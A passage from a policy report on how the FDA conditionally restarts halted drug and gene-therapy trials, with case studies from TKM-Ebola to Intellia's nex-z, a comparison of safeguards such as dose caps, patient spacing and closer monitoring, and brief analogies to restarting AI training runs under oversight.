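Writing the stages into the protocol is faster. FDA already expects sponsors of Phase 2 and 3 trials to include alternatives in the protocol if they anticipate needing to change the original design. A revised protocol could start at 25 milligrams, specify the liver results that would allow 50, and require the sponsor to stop if the results were worse. FDA could review the whole plan before lifting the hold, and the sponsor could then move from one dose to the next without asking again. This works best when both sides can agree in advance on what counts as a safe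 result. If they cannot, FDA has more reason to keep the next step on hold until it has seen the data.

A cap on computing power in a restarted AI training run would raise the same question of whether the developer could lift it by sending a notice or would need permission.

### Device trials

FDA has more options with medical devices than with drugs. A company that wants to test a device posing significant risk applies for an investigational device exemption, and FDA can approve the trial with conditions or in stages. In a staged approval, the company starts with a limited number of patients while it answers FDA's remaining questions, and enrolls the rest only if FDA agrees. FDA also has more control over later changes. In the 1997 Act, Congress told FDA to let companies make some changes to a device or protocol without further approval if they notify FDA within five days. A protocol change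 qualifies only if it does not affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the scientific soundness of the plan, or participants' rights, safety or welfare. This exception implies that other changes need approval first, so a device company that wanted to remove a safety limit would generally need FDA's approval. A drug sponsor would need it only if FDA had kept that part of the trial on hold.

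## Conditional restarts of an Ebola drug and a gene therapy, 2014 to 2020

Between 2014 and 2020, the FDA let two halted programs resume by different legal routes. It replaced a full hold on TKM-Ebola, an experimental Ebola drug, with a partial one. It twice lifted a full hold on SGT-001, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, after the sponsor changed its protocol. In both programs, the FDA had to decide how much risk to accept while the reaction that had stopped the trial was only partly understood.

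### The hold on TKM-Ebola

Tekmira Pharmaceuticals, a company in Vancouver, developed TKM-Ebola, which consisted of short strands of RNA inside tiny fat particles. The drug blocked two proteins that the virus uses to copy itself and to suppress the immune system. Nobody can ethically infect people with Ebola to test a drug, so Tekmira was using FDA's Animal Rule. The rule lets FDA approve a drug on evidence of benefit in animals, but the sponsor must still show that the drug is safe in humans, as Tekmira explained in its annual report for 2014. Tekmira was gathering the safety evidence from healthy volunteers.

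In the first part of Tekmira's phase 1 trial, 19 volunteers took single doses of 0.075 to 0.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), according to BioCentury's *TKM-Ebola*. One had a release of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. A large release can become life-threatening within hours. Tekmira concluded that 0.3 mg/kg was the highest dose people could tolerate without first taking steroids to calm the immune system.

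In the second part, 12 volunteers would take repeated doses of 0.06, 0.12 or 0.24 mg/kg. Each dose was below the 0.3 mg/kg limit, but the seven daily doses of 0.24 mg/kg that Tekmira later planned would total 1.68 mg/kg.

FDA stopped the trial between its two parts, in early July 2014. Tekmira (2014) announced that FDA wanted more data on the mechanism of the cytokine release and a protocol change to protect volunteers before repeated dosing began. Tekmira's chief executive, Mark Murray, believed the mechanism was already "well understood". FDA evidently disagreed, because it again asked for data explaining the mechanism in its hold letter, which Tekmira (2014) reported on July 21.

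The FDA's two requests correspond to two ways of making a restart safer. If a sponsor knows what causes a reaction, it may be able to remove the cause, for example by taking an impurity out of the drug or excluding people with a particular antibody. It can then return to the original dose with some confidence. If it doesn't know the cause, it can reduce exposure by lowering the dose or treating fewer people. A lower dose makes the reaction less likely if the reaction depends on the dose, and treating fewer people limits how many it can harm. But the cause is still there, so the reaction may return when the dose goes back up.

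### Treating patients but not volunteers

Ebola was meanwhile spreading through West Africa. On August 7, Tekmira announced that FDA had changed the full hold to a partial one. Doctors could now give the drug to people with a confirmed or suspected infection, but healthy volunteers still could not take it. Only 17 days earlier, Tekmira had been preparing its complete response and expected to resolve the hold by the fourth quarter. The outbreak is therefore a more likely reason for the change than new cytokine data.

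FDA had said that use in another population, such as patients with the disease, "might have an acceptable risk-benefit balance" (quoted in Gaffney, 2014, *FDA Partially Lifts Clinical Hold on Experimental Ebola Treatment*). This reasoning fits the 1987 rule's ban on "unreasonable" risk, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what the person taking it could gain.

Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one person out of 100. If 100 healthy volunteers take it, one dies and nobody's health improves. Suppose instead that 100 Ebola patients take it, 45 of whom would die without it, and the drug saves ten of those 45. The reaction kills one patient, so nine more survive than would have without the drug.

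The argument depends on the drug saving those ten lives. If it doesn't work, the patients are in the same position as the volunteers, with one death and no benefit. In August 2014 the evidence that TKM-Ebola worked came from animals. *Experimental Treatment of Ebola Virus Disease with TKM-130803* (Dunning, Sahr and colleagues, 2016) reports that in monkeys, daily doses of 0.5 mg/kg had prevented every death from an otherwise lethal infection, and 0.2 mg/kg had saved about two thirds. But survival fell from 67 percent when treatment began 72 hours after infection to zero when it began at 96 hours.

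The risk may also differ between patients and volunteers. Severe Ebola already causes leaking blood vessels and organ damage, so a cytokine reaction could be more dangerous for a patient. It could also be less likely, because late-stage infection may dampen the immune response. The FDA had data only from volunteers, so it had to guess how the reaction would affect patients.

There is still a good case for the decision. Patients had no approved treatment and could die within days, whereas a volunteer lost nothing medically by waiting. Singh (2015), in *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, praised the partial lifting of holds for avoiding an "all-or-nothing" approach. But keeping volunteers out meant very sick people would be among the first to take repeated doses. The virologist Thomas Geisbert told USA Today (2014) that researchers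 usually test a drug with unknown effects in healthy people first, whereas Richard Sacra, an American doctor who received the drug after catching Ebola in Liberia, was acutely ill.

Doctors gave TKM-Ebola to five patients evacuated to the US and Europe, and to one other person as a precaution after possible exposure. Because the patients also took other experimental treatments, nobody could tell whether it had helped. Of the three patients described in published reports, two had fever and shivering linked to the infusions. Doctors stopped giving the drug to one of those two after six doses because they suspected it was making the patient worse. Patients could get the drug under the partial hold, but their treatment produced little evidence about whether FDA had judged the risks correctly.

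### The 2015 dose limit and the trial in Sierra Leone

In April 2015 FDA eased the hold again, allowing Tekmira to give healthy volunteers at most 0.24 mg/kg a day for up to seven days (Tekmira 2015). This was the top dose in the original plan for repeated dosing, so the nine-month hold had not lowered it. Tekmira planned a single group at that dose, without steroids beforehand. Its announcement contained no new explanation of the cytokine release. As far as the public terms show, FDA was limiting exposure, and the company would need permission to exceed those limits.

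By then, researchers were testing a version of the drug called TKM-130803 in Ebola patients at a treatment center in Sierra Leone. Tekmira had altered the RNA to match the outbreak strain. The researchers chose 0.3 mg/kg a day for seven days, relying on the limit from the volunteers' single doses. They infused each dose over at least two hours, watched patients throughout, and limited how many could receive the drug on one day. They treated the first four patients one at a time, waiting until each had received three doses or died before starting the next. An independent committee reviewed the results before the trial enrolled anyone else.

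Of the 14 patients who received the drug, 11 died. Two died within 48 hours of admission, and the protocol excluded them from the main analysis. Three of the remaining 12 survived to day 14. The researchers had decided to stop if the results could no longer show a survival rate above 55 percent, and they reached that point in June 2015. They had based the 55 percent target on records of 1,820 earlier patients.

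The trial did not prove that the drug was useless. Its patients had very high levels of virus, which other studies had linked to death in more than 90 percent of cases, so the 55 percent survival target was probably too high. The dose may also have been too low, since monkeys had done best at 0.5 mg/kg. If so, a limit meant to protect healthy people reduced the possible benefit to dying patients, who might reasonably have accepted more risk. However, a later study, *Pharmacokinetics of TKM-130803 in Sierra Leonean patients with Ebola virus disease*, found that patients had more of the drug in their blood than intended, and that it accumulated in the sickest. That makes underdosing less likely, though blood levels alone can't be used to determine how much of the drug reached infected cells.

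The researchers were surprised to see no clear cytokine reaction in 56 infusions. One patient's breathing worsened, but Ebola could have caused that too. They suggested that the new version might be safer because it was a ready-made liquid, without the ingredients that protect a freeze-dried drug. In tests on human blood, it triggered the release of similar or smaller amounts of two inflammatory proteins. They also suggested that advanced infection might have weakened the patients' immune response. The trial could not show which explanation was right. If the ingredients were responsible, Tekmira had removed a cause of the reactions while changing the drug for another reason.

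The FDA approved two Ebola treatments in 2020, and TKM-Ebola was not one of them. *Recent advances in the treatment of Ebola disease* describes both as antibody treatments.

### SGT-001's first two holds

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is also fatal but progresses much more slowly. Patients, mostly boys, cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibers. They typically need a wheelchair by their early teens and die by early adulthood. SGT-001, from the Massachusetts company Solid Biosciences, uses a modified virus to deliver a shortened dystrophin gene in a single infusion. Researchers measure the dose in vector genomes, the copies of the gene that the virus particles carry.

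FDA put part of the trial on hold before any patients had been treated. In a November 2017 letter, it allowed the low dose but not the higher one, according to Solid Biosciences' *Free Writing Prospectus* (2018). To get the restriction lifted, Solid had to use fewer vials per patient, take each patient's dose from a single production lot, and show that its manufacturing could support the higher dose. FDA had identified specific deficiencies, and Solid could correct them without first learning more about how patients would react.

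James Wilson, a gene therapy pioneer, resigned from Solid's scientific advisory board over the possible risks of high doses of this type of virus. In January 2018, he and colleagues published a study describing life-threatening reactions in monkeys and piglets, as the trade publication GEN reported.

On February 14, 2018, the trial's first patient, an adolescent who could no longer walk, received the low dose of 50 trillion vector genomes per kilogram. Several days later he went into the hospital. His platelet count had fallen, and then his red blood cell count. Tests also showed that his complement system was activated. This is a group of blood proteins that attack microbes but can also damage the body's own cells. He recovered fully after treatment that included steroids and eculizumab, a drug that blocks part of the complement system.

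FDA imposed a full hold in March. Solid had already responded to the partial hold, but fixing the manufacturing for the higher dose could not have prevented a reaction at the dose FDA had allowed. A partial hold protects participants only from the dangers FDA has identified, so the work it allows can still be unsafe.

The FDA lifted the full hold in June 2018, after Solid changed the protocol. Patients would receive intravenous steroids in the first weeks after treatment, and doctors would test them for complement activation and have eculizumab available to treat it. The starting dose stayed the same.

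These changes were meant to dampen the immune response with steroids and help doctors notice and treat problems early. They did not remove the cause of the reaction or reduce exposure to the virus. Solid knew that complement was involved, but not necessarily why this patient had reacted so strongly. Barry Byrne, the trial's lead investigator, was confident that the reaction had been "easily monitored and medically manageable". The case was reasonable evidence that doctors could treat a similar reaction at the same dose, but it involved only one patient.

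### From the low dose to the second hold

Two more patients had received the low dose by November 2018. In its annual report for that year, Solid Biosciences described disappointing muscle biopsies from the first three patients. One had the new protein in about 10 percent of his muscle fibers. The other two had levels so low that one of the two tests could not detect them.

When a treatment needs a high dose to work, lowering the dose can make the balance of risk and benefit worse. The first patient had a serious reaction to a dose that appeared to offer little benefit. The trial also admitted only patients with low levels of antibodies against the virus, so a boy who had received an ineffective dose might not be able to try a better one later.

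Solid therefore amended its protocol to raise the dose after three patients instead of four. It reported that the trial's safety board and the University of Florida's ethics board had approved giving the next group 200 trillion vector genomes per kilogram, four times the first dose. Before the second hold, Solid also limited the trial to patients weighing 25 kilograms or less, according to Xconomy's *FDA Lifts Solid Bio Clinical Hold, Duchenne Study Cleared to Resume*.

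The first two boys at the higher dose did well, but the third, treated in late October 2019, did not, according to *Solid Biosciences Provides SGT-001 Program Update* (2019), from the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD). Figueiredo's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on IGNITE DMD Gene Therapy Trial* gave his age as seven. Like the trial's first patient, he had complement activation and low blood counts, but he also had acute kidney injury and heart and lung problems. Citeline's *Adverse Event Concerns With Solid Biosciences' Candidate DMD Gene Therapy* suggested that the heart and lung symptoms, which had not appeared in earlier reports, may have led FDA to impose the second hold that November.

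According to Hoffman (2020), in *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on IGNITE DMD Trial of Gene Therapy SGT-001*, this was the trial's third serious safety incident, and only six patients had received the therapy. The 2018 safeguards had not prevented another complement reaction, this time at a much higher dose.

### The terms of the 2020 restart

The second hold lasted almost 11 months. In July 2020 FDA asked for more manufacturing information and updated results from every patient, and gave Solid direction on the total amount of virus each patient should receive. It lifted the hold by October 1. Solid Biosciences (2020) announced these terms:

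- The dose would stay at 200 trillion vector genomes per kilogram.
- The next two patients could weigh no more than 18 kilograms, and their safety results would help determine whether heavier patients could follow.
- A new manufacturing process would remove most of the empty virus shells, which carry no gene.
- Patients would receive eculizumab and another drug that restrains complement, C1 esterase inhibitor, as a precaution, along with more of the steroid prednisone in the first month.

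The weight limit lowered the total amount of virus a boy could receive, but not the dose per kilogram. A boy weighing 25 kilograms would have received 5 quadrillion vector genomes, while one weighing 18 kilograms would receive 3.6 quadrillion, or 28 percent fewer. The limit should help if the danger depends on the total amount of virus, but a lighter boy may be no safer if it depends on the concentration in his body, because he receives the same amount for his size.

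The first patient's reaction is a reason to doubt that the total number of vector genomes was the main problem. At the low dose, he would have had to weigh more than 72 kilograms to receive as many vector genomes as the new terms allowed for an 18-kilogram boy. But his batch may have contained more empty viral shells, so the total number of virus particles could still have mattered.

Removing the empty shells let each dose deliver the same number of genes with less virus. For example, if half the particles in the old product were empty and the new process removed 80 percent of those, each dose would contain 40 percent fewer particles. Removing the shells could eliminate a cause if they were provoking the immune system, but Solid presented the change as a way to reduce the amount of virus, not as a fix for a proven cause.

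The new process might also have changed the product, so FDA asked for evidence that it was still the same. Solid submitted a laboratory test that measured how much of the shortened dystrophin protein the therapy produced. The test provided useful evidence that the gene still worked, but it could not establish whether a patient's immune system would tolerate the new product better.

Of the conditions for restarting, the complement drugs most directly targeted the known mechanism. In 2018 doctors had planned to give eculizumab after complement activation appeared, and now they would give it beforehand. This was a stronger safeguard than monitoring alone, though it did not explain why some patients reacted and others didn't. But Solid was also changing the product and the weight of the patients it enrolled, so if the next patients did well, it would be hard to tell which change had helped or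 which the company could safely drop.

Two patients would also be too few to show that the problem was solved. One of the first three boys at the higher dose had a serious reaction. If the risk was still one in three, there would be a 44 percent chance that neither of the next two patients would have a serious reaction. Because FDA had lifted the hold completely, Solid could then raise the weight limit by amending its protocol.

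Solid expected to resume dosing in early 2021. It paused work on SGT-001 in September 2022, and by its 2024 annual report it was no longer developing the therapy, according to a trial listing from the gene-editing research program SCGE.

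## Restarts with dose caps, spaced dosing and added monitoring, 2021 to 2026

Most sponsors that have restarted trials since 2020 have combined several safeguards, as Solid Biosciences did that year, but the main safeguard has varied. FDA reviewed Larimar Therapeutics' data before allowing each higher dose. MediLink and its partner BioNTech capped the dose of a cancer drug. Rocket Pharmaceuticals left at least four weeks between patients, Intellia monitored its patients' livers more closely, and MacroGenics kept treating its existing patients but enrolled no new ones.

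Most public information about these restarts comes from the companies' announcements, which tend to give exact doses and dates but describe what went wrong less precisely.

### Data review before each higher dose

Larimar is developing nomlabofusp, formerly CTI-1601, for Friedreich's ataxia, a fatal inherited disease of the nervous system. People with the disease make too little frataxin, a protein that works in mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy. The drug supplies extra frataxin, and patients inject it under the skin.

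FDA put the whole program on hold in May 2021 over concerns about the higher dose in a monkey study, according to Ataxia UK's *Larimar Therapeutics* (2021). The 26-week study was meant to support longer treatment in people. Three of its 34 animals died, all in the two highest-dose groups. In the human trials, patients had taken up to 100 milligrams a day for as long as 13 days without a serious adverse event, as Larimar Therapeutics (2022) pointed out, but 13 days of treatment can't rule out a danger that takes months to appear.

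In August 2022 Larimar announced that it had met with FDA about what information would resolve the hold. Its complete response analyzed the monkey studies and the Phase 1 trials in detail, and in September FDA replaced the full hold with a partial one. Larimar could start a trial with a group of 12 to 15 patients. A third would receive a placebo, and the rest would take 25 milligrams daily for two weeks and then every other day for two more weeks.

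Larimar had planned to test 50 milligrams in a second group. FDA accepted the design but required that it review the first group's data and agree before anyone in the trial took 50 milligrams. The trial's independent data monitoring committee would also review the data. Because Larimar had not proposed the FDA review, FDA imposed it as a partial hold. Without the hold, the company could have moved to the higher dose on the committee's advice alone.

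FDA let Larimar restart with longer treatment, which the monkey deaths had made worrying, but at a quarter of the highest dose that people had already taken. In Phase 1, the patients on 25 milligrams had taken the drug daily for only four days.

Thirteen patients joined the first group, and nine of them received the drug. Larimar sent FDA their results, including which patients had received the placebo, as part of another complete response. Larimar Therapeutics (2023) announced that in July 2023 FDA had cleared the 50-milligram group, which would be treated for four weeks. FDA also cleared an extension trial, in which people from earlier trials could take the drug long term, but only at 25 milligrams. FDA had to review the 50-milligram results before Larimar could raise the dose further or start any other new trial in the US. Larimar had also begun talking to regulators abroad, where about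 75 percent of people with the disease live.

The FDA removed the partial hold in May 2024. An analyst quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Larimar's Friedreich's ataxia program free at last from FDA hold* had expected the agency only to allow 50 milligrams in the extension trial, and called the complete removal "a nice surprise".

By then the program had spent about 16 months on full hold and 20 on partial hold. If FDA met its 30-day deadline after each group, its formal reviews took up at most two of those 20 months. Larimar spent most of the rest recruiting, treating and studying two small groups, which it had planned to run one after the other anyway. The review requirement therefore probably delayed the program by less than 20 months, though the ban on other new US trials may have delayed it more.

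A serious problem appeared later, in the extension trial. Larimar Therapeutics (2026) reports that by June 2026, ten of the 43 people who had taken at least one dose had suffered anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can kill without prompt treatment. All ten recovered. Elsewhere, the same announcement puts the number dosed at 41. Three other people left the trial after developing hives over much of the body, which Larimar has not seen again since it started giving antihistamines. Eight more withdrew, three of them because of other side effects, leaving 22 people in the trial.

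The earlier groups had apparently shown little sign of this risk. If the nine patients on 25 milligrams had faced the same risk of about 23 percent, the chance of at least one case among them would have been 91 percent. Larimar's announcement of their results mentioned none and described the drug as "generally well tolerated". That phrase is weak evidence, since the company used it again in 2026 after ten cases of anaphylaxis. But FDA had seen the full data and cleared a higher dose, so a case in that first group seems unlikely.

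The risk of anaphylaxis may depend on how long people take the drug, or on whether they restart it after a break, when their immune system has already learned to recognize it. Nine of the ten people with anaphylaxis had taken nomlabofusp in an earlier trial, but so had most people in the extension. Only 11 were new to the drug, and even if earlier exposure made no difference, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at most one of the ten cases would be among them. If breaks do matter, a stepwise restart adds risk, because patients take the drug for a few weeks, stop while the sponsor and FDA study the results, and may later start again.

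In Larimar's extension study, thirteen patients who completed a year of treatment improved by an average of 1.0 point on a 93-point scale of disease severity, while similar untreated patients in a separate study worsened by 1.6. This is weak evidence that the drug works, because the extension has no placebo group and about half its participants have left. In November 2026 the company completed its application for accelerated approval, which would be based on the increase in frataxin in patients' skin. It was also enrolling people aged 2 to 40 in a placebo-controlled Phase 3 trial, and it hopes for approval in mid-2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Larimar completes rolling BLA for nomlabofusp in Friedreich's ataxia; cash $128.7M* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing.

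### A cap on the dose

Larimar's 25 milligrams was a starting dose, but MediLink, a Chinese company, had to accept a maximum dose. MediLink and its German partner, BioNTech, were running a Phase 1 trial of BNT326/YL202 in people with lung or breast cancer. The drug is an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a toxic substance to cancer cells, and it attaches to a protein called HER3.

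In June 2024 FDA put the trial on partial hold over concern that the drug "may, at higher doses, expose human subjects to unreasonable and significant risk", which is almost word for word the first ground for a hold in the 1987 rule. At a cancer conference earlier that month, BioNTech had reported three deaths, two among patients at the fifth dose level and one at the seventh, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA allows BioNTech-MediLink ADC trial to resume with lower, safer doses*.

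The FDA lifted the hold on August 15, about two months later. The complete response included an analysis of the trial's data, new versions of the investigator brochure and consent form, and a protocol with more safeguards, according to BioNTech's *Lift of Partial Clinical Hold for BNT326/YL202* (2024). The main safeguard was a dose limit of 3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Patients due to receive more would get that dose instead, BioPharma Dive reported.

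A dose cap makes sense only if the danger rises with the dose. The deaths alone did not establish that, since two of the three occurred at the lower of the two dose levels. BioNTech's safety review found better evidence in side effects that were common enough to compare across doses. Low white blood cell counts, which leave patients open to infection, and mucositis, an inflammation of the lining of the digestive tract, both became more frequent at higher doses. A cap would protect much less against an allergic reaction, which a small dose can trigger in someone already sensitive.

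A dose cap may make a drug less effective. Oncology Pipeline's *Dosing limit solves BioNTech's clinical hold* examined the early results for signs of this. Tumors had shrunk enough to count as a response in 42 percent of patients, and the rate was about the same in the 24 patients who had received up to 3 milligrams per kilogram as in the 29 who had received more. But tumors had shrunk by at least half in 28 percent of the higher-dose group (eight patients), compared with 13 percent of the lower-dose group (three patients).

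With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't show that anyone on a higher dose lived longer. Still, some people with advanced cancer would accept a greater risk of infection for a better chance of shrinking their tumors, and the cap removes that choice. Ideally, MediLink would have compared two or three doses in larger groups before settling on one, but that is hard to do in a Phase 1 trial that has just had three deaths.

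Because FDA lifted the hold completely, MediLink could later raise the 3-milligram limit by amending its protocol. The drug was still in development for several kinds of solid tumor in March 2025, according to a BioNTech pipeline chart (2025).

### Four weeks between patients

Rocket's RP-A501 is a one-time gene therapy for Danon disease, a rare inherited disorder that mainly damages the heart. The program has been put on hold twice, and the dose fell each time.

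After the first hold, in 2021, Rocket dropped its high-dose group and added a group of children who would receive 67 trillion genome copies per kilogram. CGTLive's *FDA Lifts Hold on Danon Disease Gene Therapy* described this as the low dose. Rocket then gave that dose to the first six patients in a Phase 2 trial, which was supposed to provide the main evidence for approval.

One of those six died in May 2025. The patient had developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid seeps out of the blood vessels and blood pressure drops sharply, according to BioSpace's *Rocket Re-Ignites Phase II Trial After FDA Lifts Clinical Hold*. Rocket paused dosing when it learned of the reaction, and FDA imposed a hold.

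One suspected cause was a drug that Rocket had added as a precaution. Some earlier patients had shown activation of the complement system, the same group of blood proteins involved in the reactions to Solid's therapy. CGTLive (2025) reported that Rocket had therefore added the drug to the treatment patients receive beforehand, hoping to reduce the activation. Such a drug may well help, but a sponsor that has given the combination to only a few people knows little about its risks.

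Rocket Pharmaceuticals announced that the FDA had let the trial resume in August 2025, less than three months after stopping it. The next three patients would receive 38 trillion genome copies per kilogram, 43 percent less than the previous dose, and Rocket would treat them one at a time, at least four weeks apart. The company also dropped the suspected drug and returned to a regimen closer to the one it had used for children in Phase 1.

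Rocket could not assume that an even lower dose would be better. The new dose was at the lower end of the range that had produced signs of benefit in Phase 1, including on heart scans, according to TipRanks' *Rocket Pharmaceuticals announces clinical hold lifted on RP-A501 trial*. As with Solid's therapy, a patient who received too low a dose might be unable to have a second infusion.

Because doctors can't take the therapy back once it is given, the four-week interval protects only the next patient. Severe immune reactions to this kind of therapy tend to begin within days or a couple of weeks, as happened with Solid's first patient. Four weeks gives doctors time to see whether a reaction starts, how bad it gets and whether treatment controls it, and to follow the patient's blood counts and liver and kidney tests over several visits. If the first patient becomes seriously ill, Rocket can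 stop before treating the other two.

This protection adds relatively little time in a small group. The third patient could receive the therapy eight weeks after the first, and another four weeks of observation would bring the total to 12 weeks. But four weeks is too short to detect slower harms or to learn whether the lower dose works. Because the heart takes months to respond, doctors would have to decide on the second and third infusions with almost no evidence of benefit, though they would know a fair amount about immediate safety.

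As with Solid's restart, a few good results would prove little. If the risk of death were still one in six, there would be a 58 percent chance that the next three patients would all survive.

The restart also made the trial harder to interpret. Rocket planned to treat 12 patients, with no control group, and to enroll the rest after the three spaced infusions, according to Indian Pharma Post's *FDA lifts hold on Rocket Pharma's gene therapy trial* (2025). If everyone treated after the restart receives the lower dose, the trial will have six patients on each dose. A modest benefit could be harder to detect in two groups of six than in 12 similar patients, particularly if the groups also received different immune treatments.

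### Closer monitoring of a one-time treatment

When the FDA stopped Intellia's heart-disease trial of the gene-editing therapy nex-z in October 2025, the trial still had room for up to 550 people. Treating them one at a time, four weeks apart, would have taken more than 40 years, so the company relied mainly on finding liver damage sooner.

The patient whose reaction led to the hold was in the heart trial, which Intellia calls MAGNITUDE. *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia's ATTR-CM gene therapy trials* (Beaney, 2026) reported that the patient had raised bilirubin as well as very high levels of liver enzymes. Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes from the blood, so a rise in both bilirubin and enzymes suggests that the damage has begun to affect how the liver works. The patient later died. Intellia attributes the death to other illnesses and not just to the therapy,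 according to *Phase 3 Trials of Intellia's Nex-z CRISPR Therapy Resume* (2026) by OTS, a scientific society for drugs based on DNA and RNA.

The FDA lifted the hold on the nerve-disease trial, MAGNITUDE-2, in January 2026. Intellia agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely and raised the trial's enrollment target from about 50 to 60. The heart trial stayed on hold until about the beginning of March.

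Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* suggested two likely reasons for the difference. People with the heart form of the disease tend to be older and at greater risk to begin with, and the heart trial is much larger.

The heart trial could still enroll 550 patients, while the nerve trial, which had 47, would take at most 13 more even with its higher target. One death among the roughly 450 people who had received nex-z suggests a risk of about 1 in 450. At that rate, treating 13 more people would cause an average of 0.03 deaths, and treating 550 would cause 1.2. Both figures are too high because some of the new patients would receive a placebo. The rate itself is also very uncertain because it is based on one death. But whatever the true risk per patient, restarting the heart trial could expose about 40 times as many people to it, so FDA had good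 reason to want more safeguards for that trial, even without considering the patients' age.

Under the heart trial's new terms, doctors monitor patients' livers more closely and follow guidelines on short courses of steroids, and the trial excludes more people, according to BriefGlance's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Intellia’s MAGNITUDE Phase 3 Trial for ATTR-CM*. OTS reported that those now excluded include people whose heart or circulation has recently been unstable.

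These measures depend on one another. More frequent blood tests give doctors a chance to notice liver damage while it is still mild, but that helps only if they can then do something about it. They can't withdraw nex-z after giving it. Steroids may help if inflammation is driving the injury, though it isn't clear whether they would have saved the patient who died. Excluding frail patients reduces the remaining risk, because stronger patients are more likely to survive an injury that doctors can't fully control.

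Exclusions also limit what the trial can show. If nex-z is approved, doctors will want to use it in older people with unstable hearts, but they will have less evidence about how such patients fare. John Leonard, Intellia's chief executive, stressed that the trial would still cover a broad population. Analysts at the investment firm Evercore ISI considered the changes modest and expected little disruption to the schedule. That is good for the trial, but a new patient who meets the tighter criteria still faces much the same treatment as before, though someone is more likely to catch a problem early.

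Both trials have resumed, and by spring 2026 Intellia and its partner Regeneron were working to complete enrollment.

### A stop on new enrollment

MacroGenics is testing lorigerlimab in women with gynecologic cancers. The drug is an antibody that blocks PD-1 and CTLA-4, two proteins that hold back the immune system. Blocking these proteins can help immune cells attack a tumor, but it can also cause those cells to attack healthy tissue.

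Four of the first 41 patients in the Phase 2 trial, LINNET, had life-threatening or fatal reactions. Two had severe shortages of platelets, which blood needs to clot, and one had heart muscle inflammation. The fourth lost most of her infection-fighting white blood cells and died of septic shock, according to Oncology Pipeline's *A timely lift for MacroGenics*. MacroGenics paused enrollment and told the FDA, which then imposed a partial hold, according to RTTNews' *MacroGenics lorigerlimab study in ovarian cancer back on track*. MacroGenics (2026) announced both the pause and the hold on February 23.

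The company could not enroll new patients, but those already in the trial could keep taking the drug. There is a sound medical reason for this distinction. Doctors know how a current patient has tolerated the drug and whether her tumor is shrinking, which they can't know about a new patient. If her tumor is shrinking, stopping treatment could shorten her life. But roughly one in ten patients had just had a life-threatening reaction, and someone who has done well for two months could still have one in the third. A patient whose tumor is still growing would be accepting that risk for very little benefit.

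FDA lifted the hold in April, about two months after imposing it. MacroGenics announced that new patients now join under a revised protocol with extra measures against blood and heart damage. The condition for restarting was closer monitoring. MacroGenics had one advantage over Rocket in making its case, since more than 300 people had taken lorigerlimab in earlier trials and reviewers could compare the four reactions with data from those trials.

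FDA can also lift an enrollment stop in stages. In September 2022 it barred new participants from Avidity Biosciences' trial of AOC 1001, a drug for myotonic dystrophy, the muscle disease PepGen is also trying to treat. Patients already in the trial could continue, according to the company's announcement, which PPMD (2022) republished. FDA relaxed the limit in steps and removed it in October 2024, as Avidity Biosciences (2024) announced.

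Deswal (2024) noted in *FDA lifts clinical hold on Avidity's lead antibody conjugate therapy trial* that the hold followed a serious adverse event in a newly enrolled patient, but that Avidity did not disclose the details. Without them, an outsider can't judge whether two years was too long, or know why FDA thought it safe to admit some new patients before others. The long restriction did not deter Novartis, which acquired the company in February 2026.

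### How the conditions compare

These conditions work in different ways. Suppose a sponsor wants to treat 12 more patients with a one-time therapy, and each patient has a one-in-six chance of a severe reaction within four weeks.

| Condition | Patients treated, on average | Severe reactions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Dose cap that halves the risk | 12 | 1 |
| Four weeks between patients, stopping after the first reaction | 5.3 | 0.9 |
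| Enrollment limit of three | 3 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring that lets doctors control half of the reactions | 12 | 2, one of them under control |

Only the dose cap makes the treatment itself safer, and only if the sponsor is right that the reaction depends on the dose. Spacing works even if nobody understands the cause, provided the reaction appears before the next patient's infusion. But it is slow, and even if all goes well, the 12th patient is treated 44 weeks after the first. An enrollment limit produces the fewest reactions because it treats the fewest people, so it also yields the least evidence. Monitoring lets the trial run at full speed but helps only if there is a treatment for whatever it finds.

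The table omits data review of the kind used in Larimar's case because it doesn't directly protect anyone. Data review determines who decides on the next step, and how much those people can learn depends on how many patients the sponsor has treated and for how long.

Spacing doses and limiting enrollment depend on a trial having separate patients, so that investigators can respond to one patient's reaction before dosing others. An AI training run usually produces a single model, which makes those two conditions harder to copy. But a developer could stop at each checkpoint and test the model before continuing, which would be closer to Larimar's reviews.

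The two programs that FDA released in steps were also restricted the longest. The stepwise easing did not necessarily cause the delay, since Larimar had already spent 16 months on full hold before the steps began. In the other cases, FDA lifted the hold completely within about four months, and the sponsors' own protocols contained the conditions.

| Drug | Trigger | Main conditions | Time on hold | Later result |
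|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomlabofusp (Larimar) | Deaths of three out of 34 monkeys | FDA review of data before each higher dose | 16 months full, then 20 months partial | Ten cases of anaphylaxis by June 2026; approval application complete in November 2026 |
| AOC 1001 (Avidity) | Serious adverse event, details undisclosed | Limits on new enrollment, eased in steps | Two years, partial | Hold removed in October 2024; Novartis bought the company in February 2026 |
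| BNT326/YL202 (MediLink and BioNTech) | Three patient deaths | Maximum dose of 3 mg/kg | Two months, partial | Still in development in March 2025 |
| RP-A501 (Rocket) | Death of one patient out of six | Dose 43 percent lower; three patients at least four weeks apart | Under three months | Cleared in August 2025 to treat the three patients, then fill the remaining places |
| Nex-z, nerve disease (Intellia) | Liver injury and death in the heart trial | Closer liver monitoring | About three months | Enrolling in spring 2026 |
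| Nex-z, heart disease (Intellia) | Liver injury and death of one patient | Closer liver monitoring, steroid guidelines, more exclusions | About four months | Enrolling in spring 2026 |
| Lorigerlimab (MacroGenics) | Four life-threatening or fatal reactions among 41 patients | No new patients during the hold; added blood and heart safeguards afterwards | Two months, partial | Cleared to resume enrollment in April 2026 |

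## How often trials are held, how long holds last and what stays secret

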